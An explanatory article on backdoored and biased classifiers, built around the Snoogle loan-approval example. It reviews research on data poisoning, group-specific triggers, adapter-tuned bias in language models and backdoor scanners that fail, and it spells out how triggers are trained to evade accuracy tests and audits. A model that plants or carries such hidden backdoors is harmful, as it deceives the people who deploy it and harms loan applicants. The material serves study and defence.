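# Backdoored and Biased Models That Pass Accuracy Tests: The Loan-Approval Example and the Limits of Detection

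## A bank, a vendor and a loan classifier

A backdoored machine-learning model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input meets a condition an attacker chose in advance. A biased model treats members of one group worse than other people in the same circumstances. Either can score as well as a model without these flaws on the accuracy test a buyer would naturally run. The standard illustration is a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a company it cannot fully trust.

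### The Snoogle example

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that wants a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories. The classifier would take a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and output "approve" or "refuse". A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called weights, until its outputs closely fit the known outcomes of past cases, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Training takes computing power and expertise, so the bank hires an outside company, called Snoogle in the paper.

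When the classifier arrives, the bank wants to know how well it works. Checking it on the cases it learned from would prove little, since it could have memorised them. The usual method is a held-out test, in which the tester sets some labelled cases aside before training and later counts how many the classifier gets right. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, did this with records of 30,000 credit-card clients, training on 24,000 and keeping 6,000 for the test. Snoogle's bank does the same on a smaller scale, with cases that resemble the applications it expects to receive. The classifier passes, and the bank starts using it.

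Snoogle, however, has kept a secret key. Suppose a customer applies for $20,000 and the classifier rejects the application. Snoogle runs the form through a small program with the key and gets back almost the same form, with the amount changed to, say, $20,013. The classifier approves it. The customer's income, age and address are unchanged, and the new form looks like any other to a loan officer. Snoogle can do this for any customer, and sells it as a "profile-cleaning" service.

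The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that switches it on (here, the right last digits in the loan amount) is its trigger. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, x is a form and h(x) is the classifier's decision, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Snoogle's training procedure produces the classifier h and a key. A second procedure, Activate, takes any form x and the key and returns a form x′ that is very close to x but gets the opposite decision, so h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h from a classifier that honest training would have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

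In the story, the key is used only to turn refusals into approvals, but the minus sign means it also turns approvals into refusals. Someone who has the key and can alter a form on its way to the bank could get a creditworthy customer rejected.

### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Or Zamir, one of the paper's four authors, summed up the result in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), saying that someone could design a model "to be biased in a way that is completely undetectable." "Biased" is a fair word, but the bias in the loan story favours whoever pays Snoogle, and no group of applicants fares worse because of who they are. The phrase "a bad loan model" can refer to three different failures, which hurt different people.

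A standing bias is worse treatment of a group on ordinary applications, with no trigger involved. For example, the model might refuse loans to women but approve them for men with the same income and credit history. This harms the refused applicants and also the bank, which turns away good borrowers and, in many places, breaks the law. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, among other rules, require lenders to show that their risk models do not discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups. The paper also cites earlier studies that found such biases in credit scorecards, with machine-learning models especially prone to them. Often nobody intended the bias and nobody gains from it, but someone could also plant one on purpose, such as a prejudiced employee of the vendor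 or a rival lender that wants the customers the bank refuses.

The usual way to look for a standing bias is a matched-pair audit. The auditor submits applications in pairs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, and compares the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, built 1,500 such pairs of mortgage applications for a language model to judge. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value; one carried a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma 3, an open model from Google with about 12 billion weights, showed no difference in approvals between the two. (Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and gives their own views.)

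Snoogle sells a backdoor that anyone's application can trigger. Snoogle gains, and so do its customers, at least until they have to repay loans they cannot afford. The bank is the victim because it lends to people it meant to refuse, and honest borrowers may cover the defaults through higher interest. A matched-pair audit finds nothing wrong, and that result is in a sense correct, because the trigger works equally well for everyone.

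The remaining failure combines the other two. A backdoor may work only for members of one group, so that the model misbehaves when the form contains the trigger and the applicant belongs to that group. If Snoogle's last digits bring approval only to men, the men who buy the service gain, the bank loses money as before, and women cannot buy the same favour. If the digits bring refusal, and only to applicants whose names or addresses suggest a particular ethnic group, those applicants are harmed and whoever wanted them kept out benefits. That person also needs a way to get the trigger onto the form, which a broker who fills in applications for clients or an employee at a branch would have. The extra trouble gives the attacker deniability, because the model treats matched pairs alike unless the auditor happens to put the trigger in them, and the discrimination falls only on the people the attacker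 picks.

A standing bias and a backdoor of this last kind can overlap. If the trigger is something that honest applicants write all the time, such as a round loan amount or a common postcode, no one has to plant it, and the backdoor is a standing bias for the people who meet the condition. A useful backdoor needs a trigger that is rare in ordinary applications.

### Who could do it

The vendor is the culprit in the story. It controls the training data, the algorithm, the random numbers the algorithm starts from and the file the bank receives, so it can cause any of the three failures. But a bank that trained the model itself with honest staff could still end up with a bad one.

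One way to corrupt the model is through its training data. Banks get records from credit bureaus, brokers, merged competitors and firms that label documents. In data poisoning, a contributor alters or adds examples so that the trained model will behave as he wants. He never touches the model, because the bank's engineers build in the fault when they train on his records. Those records might include a few hundred invented loans with a peculiar last digit, all marked as repaid.

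A backdoor or bias can also come from a model that somebody else has published. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller data set for the task at hand. Often they leave the original weights alone and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter, which people then share as a separate file. Whoever made a downloaded model or adapter is in much the same position as Snoogle, except that the bank may not know who they are. An adapter does not need to be large to bias a model. Tripathy and Buckmann gave a model a consistent bias by tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in one of its layers. For a model of Gemma 3's size, that is less than one added number for every two million original weights.

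Tripathy and Buckmann also found a way to introduce bias without changing the model's weights. They had a second language model rewrite the instructions that accompany each mortgage application, and it produced wordings that caused significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names without explicitly asking for it. So a supplier who provides only the instructions, for a model no one has tampered with, could also be responsible for biased decisions.

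### What the bank can see

How much the bank could find out depends on what it may inspect. With black-box access, it can only send applications and read the decisions. With white-box access, it can also read the weights. (Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms for what the person looking for the backdoor can see, but much of the security literature uses them for what the attacker can see.) The bank may also have access to the training data or to the training records, which log the data used, its order, the settings and the random numbers.

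| How the bank gets the model | Who could tamper with it | What the bank can normally inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs it and the bank sends applications | The vendor | Decisions only |
| The vendor trains it and delivers the file | The vendor | Decisions and weights; the training data if the bank supplied them |
| The bank trains it on records from outside | A contributor of records | Decisions, weights, training data and training records |
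| The bank downloads a model or adapter and fine-tunes it | The author of the download | Decisions, weights, and the data and records of its own fine-tuning; rarely the author's |

The bank that trains its own model sees the most, but someone there still has to notice a few hundred false loans among perhaps millions of real ones. In the other cases, the bank has to negotiate for what it lacks. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's reading of a survey of UK financial firms, lists audit rights and openness about training data and model behaviour among the terms that firms increasingly seek in AI contracts, presumably because vendors don't routinely provide them. One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues stays hidden even from a bank that has both the weights and the training data.

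### How lenders use such models now

The classifier in the story works from a form, much as real credit models do. Lenders use a table of facts about a borrower to estimate the probability of default, and Baesens and colleagues describe two established tools for this. Logistic models, which add up weighted facts into a score, remain the reference for regulators and the industry. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, has usually been the most accurate. A bank can train either one on its own records, so the risks of a downloaded model may seem not to apply to it.

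That may be changing. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classification methods on 14 sets of default data, and the newest tabular foundation models, especially TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Developers train these models in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. The lender then gives the trained model its past loans and the new applications, and gets predictions back without changing the model's weights. The gains were largest where the lender had few records or few defaults. These benchmark results don't measure how many banks have switched, but they now give lenders a reason to use ready-made weights from an outside developer, even for plain form data.

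Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard as credit-risk models on their own and typically do worse than established models on data in tables. Most comparisons use the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen client who paid; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for a gradient-boosting model on loan repayment and 0.67 for the best of three small language models used without tuning. Datta and Prahallad gave a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, twelve labelled examples and then 2,000 card clients to judge. It reached 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest (another method built on decision trees), but it caught 47% of the actual defaulters, against the forest's 37%. Its AUC rose to 0.78 when they added the forest's estimate to the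 prompt. This was one small study on one data set, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so it is too little evidence to conclude that language models cannot do the job.

Researchers mostly propose a hybrid, in which a language model reads text that a scorecard cannot use, such as a loan description, and passes its output to a conventional model. A bias or backdoor in the language model could then affect the credit decision through that input, and a bank that examined only the conventional model would miss it.

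Surveys differ widely on how many financial firms use AI in lending. In 2024, 16% of the UK financial firms in a regulators' survey used AI for credit risk assessment and another 19% planned to, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 54% of financial firms worldwide are piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting, and that 63% build internal workflows on foundation models from outside. In a survey from SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, 299 of 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), but that survey counts older predictive models as AI. The first two surveys include insurers, payment firms and others that may never make a loan. All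 three count everything from decision trees to chatbots, so they don't show how many banks let a bought-in language model decide on loans. Probably few do, since fewer than 10% of firms in the 2026 edition of the UK survey expected AI agents, programs that act with some independence, to take high-impact steps such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments, as Lewis Silkin reports.

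The bank's reliance on an outside vendor is the part of the story that looks most like current practice. A third of AI uses in UK finance came from third parties in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). By 2026 the share was 39% of AI systems, and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business, as summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The sample changed between the two surveys and covers only the firms that took part, so the rise is less certain than the shares themselves. Of the highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurance and on contracts, which in the story would mean the bank relying on Snoogle.

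Banks also do not expect to look inside these systems much more in future. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at the Bank's meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said the traditional effort to understand a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI, and some wanted to put more weight on testing and monitoring results instead. Snoogle's classifier passes the test of results that the bank runs before it signs, and monitoring starts only once the bank is already using the classifier to make loans.

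## Why test accuracy does not move

A model's score on a held-out test barely changes when a fault affects only a few of the test cases. For example, an invented lender receives one million loan applications a year and has 10,000 held-out applications with known outcomes. A model without the fault decides 90% of the 10,000 correctly, so it makes 1,000 errors.

### A small group in a large average

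Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each group, weighted by the group's share of the test. With two groups, whose shares are w₁ and w₂ and whose accuracies are A₁ and A₂, the overall accuracy is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applicants, or 2%, belong to a minority. The honest model gets 20 of them wrong. The vendor instead delivers a biased model that wrongly refuses another 30. Accuracy for the minority falls from 90% to 75%, but overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.7%.

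A test score varies by chance with which applications end up in the test, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score near 90% on 10,000 cases, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.6 points on either side of the score. A bank that expected 90% and measured 89.7% could not rule out chance as the explanation. Yet the bias wrongly refuses an extra 3,000 of the 20,000 minority applicants each year.

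The vendor can also remove the 0.3-point drop by correcting 30 errors among the other applicants.

| Model | Errors among the 200 | Errors among the other 9,800 | Accuracy for the 200 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 980 | 90% | 90.0% |
| Biased | 50 | 980 | 75% | 89.7% |
| Biased, with 30 errors corrected elsewhere | 50 | 950 | 75% | 90.0% |

Correcting existing errors to offset added ones takes skill, but the vendor doesn't have to do this, because the bank knows only the accuracy it was promised and not what the vendor could have achieved. A vendor that can build a 91% accurate model but has promised 90% can add 100 errors per 10,000 applications, in whichever cases it chooses, and still deliver the promised accuracy.

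Without such a correction, overall accuracy falls by the group's share of applicants multiplied by the fall within the group. A 15-point fall within the group keeps overall accuracy inside the 0.6-point margin only if the group makes up less than about 4% of applicants. If the model got every member of the group wrong, the group would have to be smaller than about 0.65% of applicants, or 65 people in the test. Women make up half of all applicants, so a 15-point fall for them would lower overall accuracy by 7.5 points, which any bank would notice.

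Accuracy also counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally. Suppose the honest model's 20 errors in the minority were ten of each. A model that wrongly refused 20 creditworthy members and wrongly approved nobody would also score 90% for the group, but it would turn away twice as many creditworthy people. A tester looking for bias therefore has to compare the two error rates as well as the accuracy.

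### Measured cases

The invented figures are close to a real result. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack meant to corrupt a classifier's decisions for one subgroup without changing its decisions for everyone else. The attacker can only add records to the training data. He cannot see the other records or the model's weights, but he has similar data of his own. He copies records of people in the target subgroup from that data, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training set.

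One experiment used UCI Adult, a standard collection of 48,843 records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without poisoning, a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, was 83.7% accurate on this data. The attacker then added two false records for every genuine record of a Black woman who had finished high school, and the network's accuracy for that subgroup fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

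With one false record for each genuine member, the attack also lowered accuracy for people outside the target, by 1.4 points on average across the five subgroups that suffered most. That is more than the invented lender's 0.6-point margin, so a bank might have noticed the drop if it knew what an untampered model would have scored, but it has no such model to compare with. The side effects were smaller on film reviews, where Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. The five worst-hit clusters lost 30.3 points on average, and accuracy on the rest never fell by more than one point. Any single figure is unreliable, because the researchers report the worst-hit subgroups out of many, and those in UCI Adult had between 10 and 100 records each. The pattern is more convincing because it also appeared in text and images.

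The attack works when a model is flexible enough to judge a subgroup mainly by that subgroup's own records. In the extreme case, the model gives each subgroup its most common label, so the attacker only needs the false labels in the subgroup to outnumber the true ones. A less flexible model has to fit one simple rule to everybody, and correct records from similar people outside the subgroup limit how much the false labels can change that rule. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial data. The poisoned records barely moved the boundary that a logistic model drew between the two classes, but they bent the boundary of a larger neural network around the targeted subgroup. This suggests that a traditional logistic scorecard is harder to poison against a small group than the newer models that lenders are considering.

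Gupta and colleagues then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data, and the results suggest limits on what an attacker can do. A subgroup that made up 3% of UCI Adult lost up to 80 points of accuracy under the largest model. An 80-point loss in a group that size lowers overall accuracy by 2.4 points, which a test on 10,000 examples would detect. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would pick a smaller group, but in the experiments on internet comments and celebrity photographs, the smallest groups lost only 4 and 9 points on average. The model did not extend the false labels to the rest of the group. For mid-sized groups, the loss depended heavily on the model. One subgroup of 314 comments lost 2 points under the smallest version of BERT and 82 under a larger one.

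Group size is probably not the whole explanation. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studied simpler linear models on UCI Adult and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found no link between a subgroup's size and how easily an attacker could damage it. An attacker would have to try several groups on their own data to find one both small enough to stay hidden and easy to poison.

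Poisoning a model against a large group does lower its overall accuracy. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) used poisoned records to push models towards deciding by gender alone. They tested the attack on three data sets, including German credit records in which the smaller gender group made up almost a third, and added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. For a logistic model on the credit data, the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions widened by 78 points, but accuracy fell by 23.5. Across all combinations of data and model, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points. At this level of poisoning, the results contradict the paper's description of the attack as one that preserves performance, and even a modest accuracy test would have led a buyer to reject most of the models.

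With language models, the group's share of the test can be close to zero, because buyers often judge them by general benchmarks that contain few questions about social groups. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on harmless-looking stories written by a biased model. They then asked the models questions such as who was more likely to have committed a crime, where the right answer was always "unknown". The bias score rose by 16 to 25 points on average, depending on the model, while general abilities stayed largely intact. These figures use the highest score reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. In *PoisonForge* (2026), which covers models with 2 to 32 billion weights, the planted behaviour appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on tasks other than the target, so a buyer who tested those other tasks would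 have seen almost no sign of it.

### Finding the group

Testers can detect a standing bias by scoring the minority separately. On 200 minority applications, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% is about seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The tester must know which group to test, but does not need the weights or any special tool.

A bank that knows its applicants' sex, age and ethnic origin can start by checking for bias on each, which takes an afternoon. But a bias may affect only a combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes (female or not, under 30 or not, born abroad or not, and so on) divide the applicants into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups. If the hypothetical lender's 10,000 held-out applications are evenly spread, each subgroup has about ten. Testing every subgroup at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 5%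 of them, or 51, by chance even if the model were unbiased.

The biased subgroup would not stand out among the false alarms either. With ten applications per subgroup, 90% accuracy means one error on average and 75% means two or three, but the model makes three or more errors on an unbiased subgroup about 7% of the time. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the tester would have to ignore any subgroup with fewer than seven errors out of ten. The model would make that many errors on the biased subgroup in fewer than one test in 200.

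Broader groups are much easier to check. A group defined by two of the attributes contains about 2,500 applications, enough to make a 15-point gap unmistakable. There are 180 such groups, so the tester would still get a few false alarms. But a bias doesn't have to follow a broad group. If a subgroup can be defined by any number of the attributes, each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, which gives 59,049 possible groups.

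Real applicants are also not spread evenly across groups. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, even though they grouped patients only by sex and five age bands. They tested models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and only 50 of their 5,520 test images came from patients over 80. They left that group out of their main results because the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

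The targeted group may not match any named category. Jagielski and colleagues chose some subgroups by race, sex and education, and formed others by clustering records that their own neural network processed in similar ways. The clusters were usually easier to damage. On UCI Adult, the five worst-hit clusters lost 36.7 points on average, against 19.5 for the five worst-hit demographic subgroups. A prejudiced employee would have no reason to target such a cluster, but a rival lender might, to spoil the bank's decisions about a profitable set of customers. The bank would not find that cluster by checking a list of protected groups. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse and carefully annotated validation set as a possible defence, but add that it requires "knowledge of the subpopulations that may be attacked".

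### When the test shares the taint

All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. A bank that trains on outside records usually sets aside some of them for testing, so whoever corrupted the training data has probably corrupted the test data too.

Suppose a contributor has marked 30 good borrowers as defaulters among the 200 minority applicants in the invented lender's test. The honest model approves all 30, which the test counts as extra errors, so it scores 75% for the minority and 89.7% overall. The biased model has learned from similar records to refuse these people, so it scores 90% for the minority and 90.0% overall. A bank choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the biased one. Scoring the minority separately makes the honest model look even worse, because its 75% is seven standard errors below 90%. More test data from the same contributor would strengthen the wrong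 conclusion.

The same thing happens with a trigger. If some of the invented loans with the attacker's peculiar last digit end up in the test set, still marked as repaid, the backdoored model is scored as right on them and a clean model is scored as wrong on some. Lenders' labels are also incomplete, because lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Kulkarni and colleagues reproduced part of this situation with the X-rays. For one demographic group at a time, they changed labels from pneumonia to no finding in the training data and in the validation data used to monitor the model during training, but not in the final test data. When they changed three-quarters of the pneumonia labels for patients under 20, the models missed significantly more pneumonia in that group. Overall performance did not change significantly. Neither did the AUC for the under-20s,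 because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, and a model can rank patients well while putting too many sick ones below the cut-off for a diagnosis.

They report the same pattern for women, which is harder to accept. Women made up 41% of the test images, so a marked rise in missed cases among them must change the total unless the results for men improved. Five rounds of training and testing may have been too few to confirm a real change. The result for the under-20s is more consistent with the weighted average, since they made up only about 8% of the test. In both cases the researchers could see the harm only because they had clean test labels and checked each group separately.

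### Triggers that never come up

A model with a trigger can pass even a large test with perfect labels, because the test is unlikely to contain the trigger. Suppose one ordinary application in a million contains it. The chance that the trigger is absent from all 10,000 of the invented lender's test applications is (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Seeing no failures in n tests shows only that failures are probably rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the lender could still face up to 300 failures a year among its million applications. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take three million labelled applications, which is three years'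 worth of business.

Even this bound is generous, since it assumes the bank would recognise the failure. The model makes 1,000 ordinary errors in the test. If a triggered application turned up and the model wrongly approved it, the bank would see one more error and have no reason to examine it more closely than the others.

A larger test does help with rare errors that nobody planned. Suppose the model mishandles applicants paid in a foreign currency, who make up one in 2,000 applicants. That rate doesn't depend on the size of the test, so a test of 10,000 will contain about five of them and a test of 100,000 about 50, enough for someone to notice that most of those decisions are wrong.

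An attacker can choose how rare a secret trigger is. If the trigger is six specific digits spread across the form, and those digits are otherwise random, it appears by accident about once in a million applications. Adding a seventh digit makes it ten times rarer and takes the attacker almost no effort. To have the same chance of finding it, the bank would need ten times as many labelled applications, and labelling each one means following a loan to repayment or default.

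The attacker also decides how often the trigger appears once the model is in use. The 3/n bound applies to applications that arrive in the ordinary way, but Snoogle's customers add the trigger on purpose. If 5,000 people buy the profile-cleaning service, the lender gets 5,000 bad approvals in a year, regardless of the bound it calculated from its test.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if honest training produces an accurate model, a model with an undetectable backdoor must be accurate too, or the difference in score would reveal the backdoor. Triggered inputs must therefore be rare, with "vanishing density" among ordinary ones.

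Experiments on backdoors usually report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *CatBack* (2025) reports both for models that work on tabular data, including XGBoost, a widely used form of the gradient boosting that lenders rely on. On census income data, with the attack at the lowest of four strengths, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of about 85% and an attack success rate of about 99%. At ten times that strength, clean accuracy was still about 85%. Results for the other models varied more, and the success rate fell below 85% in a few settings, but a buyer who measured only clean accuracy could not have told a strong attack from a weak one.

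Scoring each group separately does not help either if the trigger works against only one group. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes how an attacker can train a model to give the attacker's answer only when the trigger appears with someone in the target group, and to answer correctly otherwise. *BadFair* (2024) reports that its attack succeeded more than 85% of the time on average against the target groups, with little loss of accuracy, and that the model treated the groups fairly when the trigger was absent. If the invented lender's minority is the target and the trigger appears by accident once in a million applications, the two coincide about once in 50 million applications, or once in 50 years of business. The model would score 90% on the 200 minority applicants in the test, the same as on everyone else.

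## How fine-tuning puts a bias or a trigger into a model

Training works by reducing a model's loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels in the training examples, added up over all the examples. The calculation treats a false label exactly like a true one. Someone who wants a model to behave in a certain way on certain inputs can therefore put examples of that behaviour into the training data, next to ordinary examples of everything else. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

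L = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + Σ ℓ(h(x\*), t).

h(x) is the model's decision on a form x, and ℓ is the error on one example. The first sum covers the ordinary examples, where y is the correct label, and reducing it keeps the model accurate. The second sum covers the planted examples, where x\* is a form with the attacker's chosen feature and t is the decision the attacker wants. Reducing this sum teaches the model the hidden behaviour.

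### Why a trigger costs less accuracy than a bias

Suppose the attacker's false loans, all marked as repaid, are for amounts ending in 13. Most people ask for round amounts, so hardly any genuine loans end in 13. The model can reduce its error on both the false and the genuine loans by approving amounts that end in 13 and judging all other applications on their merits.

A standing bias is harder to fit because genuine records of similar people contradict the false ones. The model can then reduce the second sum only by getting some ordinary examples wrong.

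*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured this difference with images. Changing the labels of training images visibly lowered accuracy. A trigger worked on 97% to 100% of the images that contained it and often left accuracy on clean images close to normal. On pictures of clothing, the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, in a linear model with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

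The ordinary examples also teach the model when not to show the planted behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) issue a hidden command. The backdoor stayed hidden only if the training data contained at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones. With fewer ordinary examples, a tester could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

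Fine-tuning is a convenient way to add a bias or a trigger because the model already has its ordinary abilities, so the attacker only has to add one behaviour. An adapter can be enough, as Mada showed in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* with five open models that otherwise behaved normally. A vendor can instead set the weights or random numbers directly, and some backdoors stay dormant until the buyer adapts the model.

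### The mortgage study

Tripathy and Buckmann give the clearest lending example, because they examined the same model before and after adding a bias. In their audit of 1,500 matched pairs, the untuned Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two applications got different decisions in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. If each of those 22 had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would come up 83% of the time (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which rules out all but a very small bias. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ between the groups either.

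The model processed the two groups' applications differently. Gemma 3 has 48 layers, each of which takes a long list of numbers representing the application, alters it and passes it to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the list for each White-named application from the list for the matching Black-named one and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. In the two layers they checked, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the lists themselves. The average difference was much smaller when they paired two White-associated names or two Black-associated ones, so the model's numbers reflected something about race beyond the names being different words.

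Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether this signal could change a decision. While the model judged an application, they added a multiple of the average difference to its internal numbers, a technique called steering. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names. When the researchers pushed these applications towards the Black average in the middle layers, at 40 times the natural strength, the model refused nearly all of them. Pushing Black-named applications equally hard towards the White average had much less effect, so the refusals were probably not caused by the size of the disturbance alone.

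Steering in the last layers had no such effect, perhaps because the model had stopped using the signal by then. But when Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from those late layers and added it in the middle layers, all 32 approvals became refusals at only 10 times the natural strength. They conclude that the late signal still carries information relevant to the decision. However, the late difference is much longer, so each multiple of it changes the activations more, which may explain some of its greater effect.

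Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also passed the audit, but steering worked mainly on applicants with Black-associated names. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed too, but steering made its answers incoherent before it could reverse them reliably. In Gemma 3, the push at 40 times its natural strength was about 40% as large as the list it was added to, far larger than any push that occurs when the model reads a real form. The experiment shows that the model holds information about race that could reverse its decisions, but not that this information affects any decision in normal use.

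The experiment that rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged gave uneven results. In the most effective of four runs, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names, on 500 pairs that the search had not used. In the least effective, the rates were 19.6% and 17.8%. None of the instructions mentioned race, but two of the four told the model to consider the applicant's name, and those two produced by far the largest gaps. A bank that read the instructions would have good reason to question them.

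Fine-tuning leaves no such wording to read. Tripathy and Buckmann trained their 5,888-number adapter on 500 pairs of applications. Their loss had two parts, much like the formula above. One part shrank as the approval probability for Black-associated names approached zero. The other grew as the approval probability for a White-associated name moved away from the untuned model's figure for the same application. They trained the adapter three times and tested it on another 500 pairs, with different names and different combinations of financial details. The adapter produced a consistent bias each time, and the computing cost less than a dollar.

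The test used new names, so the model cannot simply have memorised the names in its training data. It had learned to refuse people whose names had something in common. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the untuned model already distinguished the groups internally but had learned to ignore the distinction, so the adapter only had to connect it to the decision. The steering results fit this explanation, but Tripathy and Buckmann did not test whether an equally small adapter could teach a bias about something the model did not already represent.

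A matched-pair audit would catch this bias, and the researchers' own test was in effect such an audit, so the study doesn't show that anyone could hide it. The study also doesn't show that the tuned model would pass an accuracy test. The paper reports only approval rates after tuning, and because the applications are synthetic, there are no repayments or defaults to score the model's decisions against.

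The invented lender's tuned model could refuse every member of a group and still pass the accuracy test if the group were small enough. The untuned model approved about 27% of applicants, so these refusals would change about 27% of the decisions for that group. If the group made up 2% of applicants and every lost approval had been correct, overall accuracy would fall by 0.02 × 27, or 0.54 points. That is just inside the lender's 0.6-point margin, provided the tuning changed nothing for anyone else. If the group made up 10% of applicants, accuracy would fall by 2.7 points and the lender would notice.

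### A trigger for one group only

*BadFair*, from 2024, describes a bias that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so a matched-pair audit would miss it. Its main experiment used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify internet comments as toxic or harmless. The attack was meant to make the model label toxic comments as harmless if they contained the trigger and were about Jewish people. The trigger should have had no effect on comments about anyone else.

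The obvious way to train this backdoor failed. The researchers added the trigger to some of the comments about Jewish people and labelled those comments harmless. The resulting model let through 97.6% of triggered comments about Jewish people, but also 97.4% of triggered comments about everyone else. Every training comment with the trigger was labelled harmless, so the model could fit those labels using the trigger alone, regardless of which group the comment was about.

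The researchers therefore added the trigger to comments about other people as well, but kept the correct labels on those comments. To fit both kinds of example, the model had to take the group into account. The added examples weakened the attack on the target group, but the researchers recovered most of the lost strength by using a second model to choose more effective trigger words.

| Training data | Attack success, target group | Attack success, everyone else |
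|---|---|---|
| Trigger with false labels, target group only | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| The same, plus triggered comments about others with correct labels | 79.5% | 24.4% |
| The same, with better-chosen trigger words | 91.1% | 21.8% |

Without the trigger, the finished model looked almost normal. Its accuracy was 88.4%, against 89.3% for a clean model, and the accuracy gap between the groups was 3.2 points instead of 2.7. Another fairness measure, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, was 18.5 points instead of 14.3. *BadFair* describes these scores as similar, which understates the change in the last one, but a buyer with no clean model for comparison could not tell that anything had changed. With the trigger present, the accuracy gap was 45.5 points.

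By comparison, when the researchers ran the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues on the same task, accuracy fell to 71.2% and the gap between the groups grew to 75.8 points without a trigger, so any basic test would have revealed the attack.

The researchers also built 50 clean and 50 backdoored models and ran two scanners on them, PICCOLO and DBS. Both scanners try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for words that push texts towards one label. For two older attacks, they classified 94% to 99% of the models correctly. For *BadFair*, PICCOLO classified 54% correctly and flagged 6 of the 50 backdoored models, while DBS classified 58% correctly and flagged 9. Guessing would score 50%. The scanners' search mixes all the groups together, which makes it hard to find words that affect only comments about one group.

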